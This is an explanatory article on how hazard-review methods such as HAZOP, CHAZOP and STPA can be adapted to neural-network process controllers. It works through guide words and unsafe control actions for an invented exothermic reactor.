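# Proposed deviation lists for neural network process controllers

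## What does a hazard review ask about a controller, and what is different about a learned one?

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a structured review in which a team works through a process plant section by section and lists deviations, the ways each section could depart from its intended operation. A deviation missing from the list gets no deliberate safeguard. Companies carry out a HAZOP before they build a chemical plant, a refinery or a water works, and often again before they modify one. Primatech, a process-safety consultancy, describes HAZOP as the world's most common method of process hazard analysis.

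The method dates from a time when engineers wrote the rules of every controller in the plant. Some plants now give part of the work to learned controllers, in which training produces the mapping from measurements to actions, usually as a neural network. The Japanese chemical maker ENEOS Materials and its supplier, Yokogawa (2023), announced that ENEOS had formally adopted a learned controller for a distillation column after a field test of almost a year. Judging by its name, the algorithm is a kernel method rather than a neural network, but a review team would face the same questions. No published standard lists the deviations of a learned controller, so a team has to borrow prompts from older methods and derive the other entries itself.

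### The control layers and an invented reactor

Most control in a plant happens in simple loops, which the US standards institute NIST describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property, such as temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and computes a value for the manipulated variable, which is the quantity the controller sets. An actuator, often a valve, carries out the command. Loops can nest, with a supervisory controller sending setpoints to field controllers that move the valves. Together the loops make up the basic control layer. Operators watch it on screens, change setpoints and step in when something looks wrong, while a database called the historian logs the measurements.

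The plant must also operate within constraints, which are limits on its variables, such as a maximum temperature. The safety instrumented system is the last automatic defence of those limits. It has its own sensors, logic and final valves, and it brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. NIST notes that this system is often independent of basic control, so that a failure in one does not disable the other, although some newer designs let the two communicate. A review team should find out which arrangement the plant has before counting the safety system as protection against a bad controller.

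The examples from here on use an invented plant. Its reactor runs an exothermic (heat-releasing) reaction, and coolant flowing through a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away. A neural network trained to maximise throughput sets the feed flow and the coolant flow once a minute, sending both values as setpoints to ordinary flow controllers. Its weights stay fixed unless stated otherwise.

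| Invented reactor | Value |
|---|---|
| Normal temperature | 85 °C |
| High-temperature alarm | 90 °C |
| Trip (automatic shutdown) | 95 °C |
| Load covered by the training data | 60 to 100% |
| Coolant temperature covered by the training data | 10 to 25 °C |

This reactor is worth reviewing for two physical reasons. First, the reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, so a rise in temperature produces more heat and, if cooling falls behind, a further rise. Engineers call this a runaway when it goes unchecked. Second, cooling depends on the coolant's temperature as well as its flow. Heat passes through the jacket wall roughly in proportion to the temperature difference across it, which is 75 degrees with coolant at 10 °C and 60 degrees with coolant at 25 °C. At the same flow, the warmer coolant therefore removes about a fifth less heat (ignoring how much the coolant warms up on its way through),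 so a flow that is more than enough in January may be too low in August.

### Where the network sits and where its training came from

A neural network can set valve positions directly. In *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the trained function calculates a valve opening between 0 and 1 from two measured temperatures in a simulated stirred-tank reactor. The ENEOS controller took over two valves that operators had been adjusting about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a conference report that Yokogawa sponsored.

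Other networks write setpoints and leave lower-level control loops to move the valves. At the drinking-water plant in Drayton Valley, Canada, the software in RL Core's *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent* adjusts the dosing setpoints for coagulant, a treatment chemical, within limits that the operators manage. Some systems only advise. Hemmadi (2025), in *The very boring ways AI is actually changing the world*, reports that engineers at chemical and pharmaceutical firms consult software from Basetwo for temperature and pressure settings. Basetwo's chief operating officer told Hemmadi that AI without physics built in might make a boiler explode by suggesting that it be heated all the way up in a few minutes.

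The network's position in the control system matters for the review. If the network writes valve positions directly, no other loop corrects the flow. If it sends setpoints to a flow controller, that controller will cancel out a drop in supply pressure, but it will follow a wrong setpoint as accurately as a right one. If the network only advises the operator, the operator's judgement is a safeguard, and its strength depends on how closely the operator still checks the advice.

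How the controller was trained matters as much. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its policy to raise the total. The policy maps the state of the plant to an action. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) write it as $u_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x_t)$, where the policy $\pi$ gives a probability distribution over control inputs $u_t$ for a state $x_t$. If the policy always chooses the same action in a given state, this becomes $u = \pi(x)$.

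Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), of Imperial College London and Shell, say in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* that running partially trained agents on production plants is infeasible for safety and economic reasons. The alternatives are to train on plant records or in a simulator. They prefer records because detailed dynamic simulators are expensive to build and maintain, and most processes will not have one. But records reflect how the plant was run, which could be any mixture of manual operation and supervisory control. In their own tests, the data came from a simulated reactor run by conventional controllers with randomised tunings, some of them presumably poor.

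ENEOS engineers trained their controller on a simulator, a dynamic model built from plant data, and went back to training whenever they could not explain the controller's behaviour. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering the ones they accepted by hand. Only after that did the controller act directly, with rule-based limits around it and the existing alarms and interlocks still active. Control Global reports a first run of 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover, and more than four years of operation since. This is good evidence that one learned controller can run for years with these protections, but weaker evidence of what it would do without the limits.

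A controller can also keep learning after installation. RLTune, described in WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, avoids early mistakes by doing its early learning on a year or two of operating history. It then adapts continuously, and operators can still take manual control. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (Coblin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar sequence using logs from a pilot unit at the Drayton Valley plant, for which no simulator exists. The agent in that study predicted sensor readings but did not control anything, so the study shows how one might prepare such a controller, but not how it behaves.

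A team reviewing a controller trained on historian data will want to know which plant conditions the records contain. If the controller was trained in simulation, the team will want to know where the simulator differs from the plant. If the controller keeps learning on the plant, the team also has to accept that its policy may change after the review.

### The anatomy of a HAZOP row

A HAZOP is recorded in a long table, and the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) give the order of its entries: intention, deviation, causes, consequences, safeguards, corrective action. A team of about five to eight people examines one node at a time, typically a length of pipe or a vessel. Someone who knows the design explains the node's purpose, called its design intent. The leader then goes through the guide words, short prompts such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse". The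 team combines each with a parameter such as flow or pressure, so "more" and "flow" give the deviation "more flow". The team asks whether the deviation could happen, whether it would be hazardous or interfere with operation, whether the operator would know, and what change would prevent it or reduce its effects.

For the invented reactor, one row might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
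| Node | Cooling jacket and its supply line |
| Design intent | Coolant removes the heat of reaction and holds the reactor at 85 °C |
| Guide word and parameter | Less + coolant flow |
| Deviation | Less coolant flow than the heat load requires |
| Causes | Supply valve sticks; pump slows; network sets a low coolant flow while feed stays high |
| Consequence | Temperature passes 90 °C, the reaction speeds up, possible runaway |
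| Safeguards | Alarm at 90 °C with operator response; trip at 95 °C |
| Action | Control engineer to find out whether the temperature can climb from 90 to 95 °C within one minute, the interval between network outputs |

Primatech warns that inexperienced teams confuse deviations with their causes and consequences. In this row, "network error" is a cause of low coolant flow and "runaway" is a consequence of it, so neither belongs in the deviation field.

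The row also shows how little of a controller's behavior a pipe-by-pipe study covers. It lists the network as one of three causes, alongside a sticking valve, and nothing prompts the team to ask under what circumstances the network would set a low flow. To examine this, the team can make the controller its own node. Primatech allows control loops as nodes, and *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) defines every node as an operational function, and each deviation as a guide word combined with an attribute of that function.

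Other methods examine control more directly. CHAZOP applies HAZOP-style questions to the computer control system, such as what happens when a single input/output card fails and takes out several signals together. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) derives hazards from unsafe control actions, which are actions that lead to a hazard in a stated context when the controller either gives or fails to give them.

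### Writing the intent that nobody wrote

Once the controller is the node, somebody has to fill in its design intent. For a conventional controller this takes a line. Suppose a proportional-integral controller, the workhorse of the basic layer, ran the coolant. Its rule would be

$$F = F_0 + K\left(e + \frac{1}{\tau}\int e\,dt\right), \qquad e = T - 85,$$

where $F$ is the coolant flow, $F_0$ its normal value, $T$ the reactor temperature, and $K$ and $\tau$ two tuning constants. A reviewer can see from this that a hotter reactor gets more coolant, and by how much, and that the rule takes no account of the feed. Model predictive control, the more elaborate industrial standard, chooses its moves by optimising over an explicit model of the process, and that too is something a team can put on the table and question.

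A trained network also has a formula, and anyone with the weights can compute its output in any state. But there is no statement of what that output should be. If the team adopts the network's own output as the intent, only a hardware fault can cause a deviation.

In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue that training data cannot replace a specification in cars. A training set is finite and may not be representative, whereas a specification covers every case that meets its terms, including cases nobody has recorded. They also estimate that only about half of the verification and testing methods recommended by the automotive safety standard ISO 26262, weighted by how strongly it recommends them, remain usable when a component has no specification.

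The reward function is the other candidate. Bensalem (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, observes that for learned control the safety and performance requirements have to become reward signals before training can use them. Much can be lost in that step. The reward in the *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* simulation penalises the squared valve opening with weight 1 and the squared error in reactant concentration with weight one million. It has no term for reactor temperature. That may be sensible for the experiment, but a HAZOP team could not get a temperature limit from it. More generally, a reward ranks outcomes from worse to better but does not mark where "worse" becomes a departure from intent. In the invented reactor the reward is throughput, so a minute at 89 °C with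 high feed may well score better than a minute at 85 °C.

So the team itself has to write the intent. This problem is familiar in machine-learning assurance. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) calls the difference between what people implicitly want from a learned component and the explicit requirements they give its developers the "semantic gap". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes safety requirements as scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unstated expectations. Even for ordinary plant, Primatech finds no universal standard for what a statement of design intent should contain, and warns that an incomplete statement leads to missed scenarios.

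A process controller's inputs are easier to define than a car's. Salay and Czarnecki's difficult example is a pedestrian detector, because nobody can fully define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, whereas a reactor temperature of 90 °C needs no such definition. But a controller that reads six measurements, each divided coarsely into ten bands, has a million possible input combinations, and no team will write a correct action for each.

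One way round this is to write the intent as limits on plant behaviour. For the reactor, the temperature must stay below 90 °C and the coolant flow must stay above a stated minimum. Such limits are short, and the team can check them without looking inside the network. They also suit a design that Salay and Czarnecki call a safety envelope, in which conventionally programmed software enforces the safety requirement and the learned component optimises within it. Their weakness is that they deliberately leave normal operation unspecified. The safety constraints in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* mark where intervention should begin and do not prescribe what the controller does before that. If the network cuts the feed from 90% to 65% for no visible reason while the reactor is at 85 °C, it has broken no limit, but an operator would still want to know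 why.

The alternative is to write a required response in stated conditions. Salay and Czarnecki give the general form, a precondition paired with a postcondition:

$$\forall x:\ \mathrm{pre}(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{post}(x, \pi(x)).$$

In every state $x$ that meets the precondition, the state and the policy's action must together meet the postcondition. For the reactor, a team might require that when the temperature is above 88 °C (an illustrative value) and rising, the next feed flow is no higher than the present one and the next coolant flow is no lower. The team can then apply guide words to this requirement. "Reverse" gives a network that raises the feed in those conditions, and "late" gives one that makes the right move several minutes after it was due.

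Such rules are harder to get right than limits. A process engineer might object that the ban on raising feed is too strict, because cold feed can briefly cool a reactor before the extra reactant adds its heat. The team would have to settle that objection before calling a violation a deviation. Somebody also has to think of the conditions. The New South Wales Department of Planning suggests adding a research chemist to the team when the chemistry is new. By the same reasoning, a study of a learned controller probably needs someone who knows its training data and reward.

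The team can sensibly write the limits first, then add responses for situations in which a limit would come too late, such as a fast temperature rise or a loss of coolant. The result is still what Salay and Czarnecki call a partial specification, which may allow many outputs for each input, whereas a complete one allows exactly one. With the invented reactor steady at 85 °C and 80% load, many feed and coolant settings would satisfy everything written above, and the team cannot justify calling any of them a deviation until it specifies more of what it wants.

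## Which HAZOP and CHAZOP guide words work for the outputs of a learned controller?

Once the team has written an intent for the controller, it can look for deviations from that intent. The usual guide words come from IEC 61882, the international standard for HAZOP studies. A British reprint of the first edition, BSI's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2001), gives seven basic words and four for time and sequence. BSI suggests a separate interpretation of each word for computer-based equipment.

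| Guide word | General meaning | Reading for data and control signals |
|---|---|---|
| No | Complete negation of the intent | No signal passes |
| More | Quantitative increase | Data pass at a higher rate than intended |
| Less | Quantitative decrease | Data pass at a lower rate than intended |
| As well as | Qualitative increase | An additional or spurious signal is present |
| Part of | Qualitative decrease | The signals are incomplete |
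| Reverse | Logical opposite of the intent | Normally not relevant |
| Other than | Complete substitution | The signals are incorrect |
| Early | Too soon by the clock | The signals arrive too soon by the clock |
| Late | Too late by the clock | The signals arrive too late by the clock |
| Before | Too soon in a sequence | The signals arrive too soon in a sequence |
| After | Too late in a sequence | The signals arrive too late in a sequence |

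The right-hand column treats a controller as equipment that passes data along, so "more" means that setpoints arrive too often. If the network in the invented reactor sends a setpoint of 100% feed when 80% was due, the deviation is "other than", and so is every other wrong number it could send. Having a single guide word for all wrong numbers is tolerable for a hand-written program, because someone can read the program to find out which wrong numbers it might produce. It is not much help with a neural network, because the number is the main thing in doubt.

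The existing treatment of "Reverse" transfers less well to a learned controller, because a control response can be reversed. For example, the network could raise the feed as the reactor heats up. Calling "Reverse" normally irrelevant is reasonable for a message, which does not travel backwards along a wire.

The team can return to the process-plant reading. BSI expects interpretations to differ between systems, and asks the team to list every sensible interpretation when a combination has several. "More" can therefore mean both setpoints that come too often and a setpoint that is too high. The second edition, IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), loosens the list further. It covers studies "using guide words", whereas the first edition covered studies using "the specific set of guide words defined in this document", and its table titles present the words as examples.

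The study leader should try the list of guide words against the system and settle it before the examination begins. BSI also warns that overly specific words may limit discussion and overly general ones may fail to focus it. People who adapted HAZOP to software have run into both problems.

### Faults in the computer

CHAZOP was the process industry's first response to computer control. The New South Wales Department of Planning, which cites Andow's 1991 guidance on computer-controlled plants for the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes it mainly by the faults it should find. These include random hardware failures, failures of several items from one cause, drops in the supply voltage or in the air pressure that drives the valves, and electronics disrupted by heat, vibration or electromagnetic interference. They also include functions that were badly specified from the start and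 software changes that weren't thought through.

All of these faults can occur in the computer that runs a neural network, and some of them raise an extra question because of the network.

If a failed input/output card freezes instead of losing its signal, the network keeps receiving plausible readings that never change, and it may go on controlling the reactor as if it were at 85 °C while the actual temperature rises. A frozen temperature reading would mislead a conventional controller too. But a network usually reads many measurements together, and a failed card may freeze some of them while others keep updating, a combination the training data may never have contained.

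Some networks base their output on recent measurements as well as current ones. When such a network restarts after a power cut, its stored measurements are missing or out of date, so the team should ask what the network will send in its first few minutes and whether the flow controllers should accept that output.

To identify common-cause failures, the team needs to know what else runs on the same machine as the neural network. If the software that keeps the setpoints within limits shares a server with the network, one crash stops both. For this kind of problem, the New South Wales Department of Planning suggests using either two independent systems or hardwired circuits for the key controls.

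Existing procedures probably need the most adjustment for software changes. Retraining alters the network's weights but can leave the program code unchanged. A plant that checks for modifications by comparing code versions would then find no difference, even though the controller might behave quite differently. The weights file therefore needs the same change control as a program.

*Safety Overview of Computer Control for Chemical Plant*, a paper by Jones from the late 1980s, summarised about fifty reports to HSE of accidents and incidents in which computerised control or its human operators failed. About half involved software, including poor specifications, unauthorised program changes and programmers who had not understood the dynamics of the process. About a third involved the interface between operator and machine, another third involved maintenance, and only a tenth involved computer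 hardware. These fractions are rough because the categories overlap and the reports covered only a few months, but they suggest that a study limited to cards and power supplies would have missed most of the problems.

A misunderstanding of process dynamics can enter a learned controller through its training data or simulator, rather than through a programmer's error. The network can then send a dangerous setpoint even when every card is healthy, the power is steady and the software is unchanged. To find such deviations, the team needs guide words that apply to the output itself.

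### Fewer words or more?

Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, looked for guide words for ordinary software and developed SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a variant of HAZOP that examines each flow of information in a computer system. SHARD began with six classes of failure, most of them taken from earlier research on computer faults: omission, commission, early, late, and two kinds of wrong value, distinguished by whether the receiver could detect the error.

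Pumfrey at first assumed that these classes were too vague to use directly, and that each project would build a table of more exact words for its own data types. In an example table, a true-or-false input could be "stuck at 0", a number could be "out of range" or "incorrect in range", and a shared data store could hold "old data".

The table did badly in its main trial, in which a team of five spent two days on part of an aircraft's electronics. The members argued over which words to put in the table, then kept finding situations that the agreed words did not suit. Each time they revised the words, they had to go back over pages they had already finished. Pumfrey called the refined words "much more of a hindrance than a help". The team also had trouble with detectability, because it was unclear whether "undetectable" meant that nobody could ever detect the error or only that this design did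 not.

So the table went, and the six classes became the guide words. A later study of a computer-assisted braking system led to one more cut. An omission or a late signal can go unnoticed just as a wrong value can, so detectability became a column of the worksheet, and the two value words became one. That left five:

- **Omission:** the communication never takes place.
- **Commission:** a communication takes place when none was due.
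- **Early:** it comes too soon, by the clock or relative to other events.
- **Late:** it comes too late, by the clock or relative to other events.
- **Value:** the data are wrong.

The trial is weak evidence for preferring short lists in general. The team covered only seven data flows, struggled with an awkward design notation and spent much of its time debating procedure. It did confirm a suspected hazard that an earlier analysis had left out. Its members thought the traditional HAZOP words were less relevant to software than the six classes, but they had not tried the HAZOP words. The braking study is more encouraging, since two analysts used the six general words to work through 73 deviations on nine data flows.

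The difficulty in using SHARD for a learned controller is the guide word "value". The other four guide words concern whether and when a setpoint arrives, and Pumfrey offers further prompts for them. For example, an omission can be total or partial, and it can happen once, repeatedly or at every third transmission. "Value" covers every error in the number itself, and Pumfrey found these errors so specific to each application that the method has no general prompts for them. SHARD will therefore help a team find a lost or delayed feed setpoint, but the team must work out for itself how a setpoint that arrives on time could be wrong.

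HILLS, the method in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, instead adds guide words. It also divides the analysis into three levels. The system level covers hardware, users and data transmission, much as an ordinary HAZOP would. The machine-learning lifecycle level covers how people built the learned component, with nodes for collecting, labelling and cleaning data, choosing the training settings and deploying the result. The innermost level covers the network's layers, one at a time in a small network and in functional blocks in a large one.

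HILLS redefines three standard words for the lifecycle level and introduces five new ones for the two machine-learning levels. The right-hand column below, which is not part of HILLS, compares them with BSI's list.

| HILLS word | Meaning in HILLS | Nearest standard word |
|---|---|---|
| Part of | Incomplete structure, definition or setting | Part of |
| Less | A smaller amount of data | Less |
| More | A large amount of data | More |
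| Wrong | Wrong setting or data value | Other than |
| Invalid | Invalid data value or flow, possibly in conflict with other components | Other than |
| Incomplete | Incomplete data value | Part of |
| Perturbed | An outside attacker has disturbed the data | Other than |
| Incapable | Nobody can label part of the data | Part of |

Most of the new words add little. "Incomplete" hardly differs from BSI's reading of "part of" for signals, nor "wrong" from "other than". "Perturbed" is a useful reminder of sabotage, but it names a cause rather than a deviation.

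The lifecycle nodes are much more useful. If the reactor team made the choice of historian data a node, "part of" would lead it to records that stop in May and contain no warm coolant, and "less" to a data set with very few hours above 90% load. Neither a pipe-by-pipe study nor a search for failed cards would find these gaps. Some nodes need replacing for a controller trained by reinforcement learning, because it has a reward instead of labels. Applying "no" to the terms of the reward would reveal a reward with no penalty for high temperature.

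The innermost level is harder to use in a process plant. In one HILLS entry, a block of the network extracts features imprecisely because there are too few layers, and the remedy is to add more. A HAZOP team at a chemical plant could not say what a single hidden layer of the controller should output, so there is no design intent from which its output could deviate. However, HILLS lets a team stop at a higher level if it has found and mitigated all the hazards there.

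*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* claims that the novelty of machine learning makes conventional methods, including HAZOP and CHAZOP, "obsolete". This is an odd claim given the paper's expectation that most of the known guide words will still apply. The case study cannot resolve this, because it does not compare its findings with those of a conventional HAZOP on the same system. It analyses the camera-based perception system of an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and steers itself in. The vehicle project also used reinforcement learning to plan motion, which is the part closest to a process controller, but the paper omits it for lack of space.

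### The feed setpoint, word by word

A better test is to apply the standard guide words to a control output and see what deviations they produce. The table does this for the reactor's feed setpoint. The deviations and verdicts were worked out for the invented plant and don't come from any published list.

| Guide word | Deviation of the feed setpoint | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No new setpoint arrives and the flow controller keeps the old one | Informative |
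| More | Feed is higher than intended | Needs a state |
| Less | Feed is lower than intended | Trivial for safety |
| As well as | A second program writes to the same setpoint | Informative |
| Part of | A single number cannot arrive in part | Trivial |
| Reverse | Feed rises when it should hold or fall | Needs a state |
| Other than | The setpoint is wrong | Trivial |
| Early | Feed rises again before the last increase has taken effect | Needs a duration |
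| Late | A cut in feed comes minutes after it was due | Needs a state and a duration |
| Before | Feed starts before coolant is flowing | Needs a state (start-up) |
| After | Feed stops after the coolant has stopped | Needs a state (shutdown) |

Only two of the eleven rows are informative as they stand. "No" makes the team decide whether the flow controller should hold the last feed or fall back to a safe one when the network stops producing output. "As well as" may reveal that the old feed controller is still switched on and conflicting with the new one. Both problems are real but unrelated to learning, and a CHAZOP of any computer controller should find them.

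Three rows are trivial, though two of them only barely. "Less" reduces production and normally makes the reactor safer, at least down to 60% load, where the training data end. "Part of" has no meaning for a single number, but it would apply to the pair of setpoints if a higher feed setpoint arrived without the matching coolant setpoint. "Other than" only repeats the concern that the network might be wrong. Pumfrey advises recording such rows as not applicable instead of dropping them, so that later readers can see that someone considered them.

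The other six rows could lead somewhere, but the team cannot yet tell whether they describe a hazard. "More" is a good example, because whether a feed is too high depends on the cooling. Suppose that with coolant at 10 °C and the coolant valve fully open, the jacket can remove the heat of 110% load from a reactor at 85 °C. With coolant at 25 °C the smaller temperature difference cuts that capacity to

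$$110\% \times \frac{60}{75} = 88\%.$$

A feed setpoint of 100% is then normal in January but too high in August. If the heat released depended on the feed alone, the August reactor would warm to 93 °C, where the temperature difference reaches about 68 degrees. That is above the 90 °C alarm and less than two degrees below the trip. The real reactor could get hotter, because unreacted material in the vessel reacts faster as it warms.

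So the row should read "feed above 88% with coolant at 25 °C". The team can then look for causes and safeguards, and an engineer can test the network at that point.

Duration matters in the same way. Suppose the temperature is climbing by one degree a minute when it passes 88 °C, and the network should cut the feed at once. The reactor will be at 89 °C if the cut comes one minute late and at 93 °C if it comes five minutes late. "Late" covers both delays, but only the second sets off the alarm. For "early", the relevant time is how long the reactor takes to respond. If an increase in feed takes ten minutes to affect the temperature, a network that adds two percentage points every minute will have added twenty before the first two have any effect.

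### Keeping the words and changing the attributes

So far every guide word has applied to the setpoint's value or timing. BSI does not limit the attributes in this way, and the British defence standard for HAZOP, DEFSTAN (2000), has separate sections on attributes, guide words and how to interpret their combinations. A controller's output has several other attributes that a process engineer would recognise. The following entries are again derived for the invented reactor.

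| Attribute of the feed setpoint | Guide word | Deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of change | More | Feed jumps from 70 to 95% in one minute |
| Response to coolant temperature | No | Feed stays at 100% while the coolant warms from 10 to 25 °C |
| Response to reactor temperature | Less | Feed falls by two points when the rise in temperature calls for ten |
| Number of reversals | More | Feed swings between 75 and 85% every few minutes |
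| Time at one value | More | Feed stays at its upper limit for a week |

All five deviations are specific enough to discuss, and none needed a new guide word. They also divide SHARD's "value" into questions a team can answer. Including two responses among the attributes is probably the most useful change, because the team can learn little about the policy from a single setpoint. To check a response, an engineer can hold the other inputs constant, raise the coolant temperature from 10 to 25 °C and plot how the network changes the feed.

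This is a fairly good case against calling the old methods obsolete. The guide words still generate deviations once the team chooses suitable attributes, and a team would still find the frozen card through CHAZOP. HILLS is right about the narrower point that neither method would lead a team to examine the training data or the reward. A team could run an ordinary CHAZOP, apply the standard guide words to the attributes above, and borrow the lifecycle nodes from HILLS.

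Pumfrey's way of searching for causes also carries over well to learned controllers. It sorts causes into faults in the flow or its source, faults that reach the source from outside, and cases where a healthy source receives the wrong command. Suppose the network raises the feed while the reactor is heating up. The source would be at fault if the policy had been trained on few fast temperature rises. The fault would come from outside if a temperature reading had frozen at 84 °C. The command would be wrong if an operator had raised the upper feed limit for a trial and forgotten to lower it. Each cause has a different remedy, and only the first involves retraining.

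Adding attributes and plant states makes the list longer. Eleven guide words applied to two setpoints give 22 combinations. Five attributes for each setpoint raise that to 110, and five plant states raise it to 550. In the braking study, 73 deviations took about 300 hours, or roughly four hours each. Much of that time went on repeating the analysis after design changes, so four hours is an upper bound. At that rate, 550 combinations would take 2,200 hours, which is more than a working year for one person. Many of the combinations will be meaningless, and the team will still have to choose among the rest.

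A team can choose guide words by first asking what the controller is permitted to do. In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026), a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation, argues that the risk comes more from an AI system's authority over the plant than from its capability. Koelemij recommends that teams ask what the AI can change, under which conditions, how close it is to the control function, and how short the path is from its decisions to a physical consequence. Asking about conditions can shorten the reactor's list considerably. If the network runs only between 60 and 100% load, and operators handle start-up and shutdown, the "before" and "after" rows drop out. The team then has to add a row for the handover, and it needs to know what enforces the load limits.

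Koelemij also warns that a compromised system might make a series of small changes, each plausible, that together use up the plant's safety margin. Every row about a single move would miss this pattern. The same could happen without an attacker, for instance if a sensor drifted slowly and the network followed it. A feed that rises by half a percentage point a day goes from 80 to 100% in 40 days, and nobody comparing one minute with the next would notice. The team will catch the rise if it applies "more" to the change in feed over a month.

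## How does STPA produce unsafe control actions for a learned controller?

HAZOP depends on a design intent, and when the controller is a trained network, the team has to write most of that intent itself. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the accidents the team wants to avoid and works back to the control actions that could cause them. An action counts as unsafe if it leads to a hazard, even if nobody has written down what the controller should have done, which makes the method attractive for a controller without a specification.

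Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, divide the method into four steps. For the invented reactor they would run as follows.

1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent, here injury and lost production. It then names the hazards, which are plant states that lead to a loss in the worst conditions. H-1 is a reactor temperature above 90 °C. H-2 is a load well below what conditions allow.
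2. The team draws the control structure, a diagram of what controls what. The operators sit above the network, the network above the two flow controllers, and the flow controllers above the valves and the reactor. Commands run down the diagram and measurements run up.
3. The team takes each command in turn and asks how it could lead to a hazard. The answers are the unsafe control actions.
4. The team asks why each unsafe action might occur, and why the plant might fail to carry out a correct command. The answers are called loss scenarios.

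Because STPA starts from hazards, it omits any odd behaviour that leads to none of them. If the team had listed only H-1, it would not have recorded the network cutting the feed from 90 to 65% for no visible reason at 85 °C. The team included H-2 to cover such cases, and Leveson and Thomas explicitly allow hazards that threaten performance rather than people.

### Four types, each with a context

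A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

- The controller does not provide it.
- The controller provides it.
- The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The controller stops it too soon or applies it for too long.

The main example in the *STPA Handbook* is an aircraft's autobrake, which applies the wheel brakes automatically on landing. Whether "brake" is a safe command depends on what the aircraft is doing. It is dangerous for the autobrake not to give the command during the landing roll, or to give it during take-off. Designers would have left out a command that was unsafe in every context. Each unsafe control action therefore has five parts: the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard. An example for the reactor is "the network provides a feed setpoint of 100% while the coolant is at 25 °C [H-1]".

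This requirement addresses a problem in the word-by-word HAZOP of the feed setpoint, where six of the eleven rows could not be judged without a plant state or a duration. In STPA, such a row is unfinished until the team adds the missing state or duration.

The context has to be the true state of the plant, not the controller's estimate of it. "The network raises the feed while the coolant is at 28 °C" is an unsafe control action. Adding "because its training data stopped at 25 °C" explains the action, and that explanation belongs in step four. Keeping the two separate is useful with a learned controller because an analyst can easily write "out-of-distribution error" in the table without asking what the network would do to the feed.

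STPA is also a worst-case method, so an action stays on the list even if a safeguard would probably catch it. For example, the row about feed at 25 °C stays despite the trip at 95 °C.

Finally, the team rewrites each unsafe action as a constraint on the controller. For example, the network must not send a feed setpoint above 88%, the jacket's limit, while the coolant is at 25 °C. This constraint has the precondition and postcondition form that Salay and Czarnecki proposed for learned components, so the analysis produces part of the missing design intent.

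### When the action is always being provided

STPA's four types of unsafe control action suit a command that a controller either gives or withholds. The reactor network sends two setpoints every minute, so "not provided" applies only if it crashes, and "provided" is true whenever it is running. Whether its commands are unsafe depends on the size of the setpoints.

Leveson and Thomas classify errors of magnitude under "provided". They divide that type into contexts where the action is never safe, where too much or too little of it is unsafe, and where its direction is unsafe. For example, an autobrake that brakes too gently on landing has provided an unsafe action. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, uses the same column for excessive, insufficient, repetitive and wrongly directed commands. The handbook calls the four types "provably complete", which is easier to accept given that "provided"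 covers every possible wrong number. Even so, the subdivision gives a team more guidance than SHARD's single word "value".

Published analyses of process equipment tend to leave out this part of the method. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* analyzes a chemical reactor that takes in a toxic catalyst and relies on water and a condenser for cooling. A computer can open or close the water valve and the catalyst valve, and the tutorial lists ten unsafe control actions for those four commands. They include closing the water valve while the catalyst valve is open, and opening the water valve more than some number of seconds after opening the catalyst valve. These entries are sensible, but a water valve that is only 5% open would satisfy a literal reading of every constraint drawn from them.

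The omission is more surprising in Larit, Zennir and Rodriguez (2025), in *Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods*, because the controller there has a continuous output. At a steelworks in Algeria, a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) algorithm holds the level of molten steel in a mould by adjusting how fast rollers withdraw the solidifying strand. The analysis replaces that output with three commands: adjust the level, increase the speed and decrease the speed. With the operator and the emergency closing system included, it arrives at 16 unsafe control actions and 33 loss scenarios. None of the 16 is a speed change of the wrong size, although an increase that is too small could let the mould overflow just as a missing one could. The table marks the duration type as not applicable to the controller. (Some of the hazard references also look swapped, since failing to speed up, which risks overflow,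 points to the underfill hazard.)

Leaving magnitude out of the analysis is partly forgivable for a PID loop, because the tuning constants fix the size of the response and an engineer can check them separately. A network has no such constants, so the same omission misses most of what could go wrong.

One way to handle a continuous output is to write the unsafe action as an inequality. The earlier cooling calculation extends to any coolant temperature. For a reactor held at 85 °C, a steady feed setpoint $F$ is unsafe when

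$$F > 110\% \times \frac{85 - T_c}{75},$$

where $T_c$ is the coolant temperature in °C. Full load becomes unsafe once the coolant passes about 17 °C, and at 25 °C the limit is the familiar 88%. A single row now covers every coolant temperature, and an engineer can run the network at a range of values and see whether its output crosses the line.

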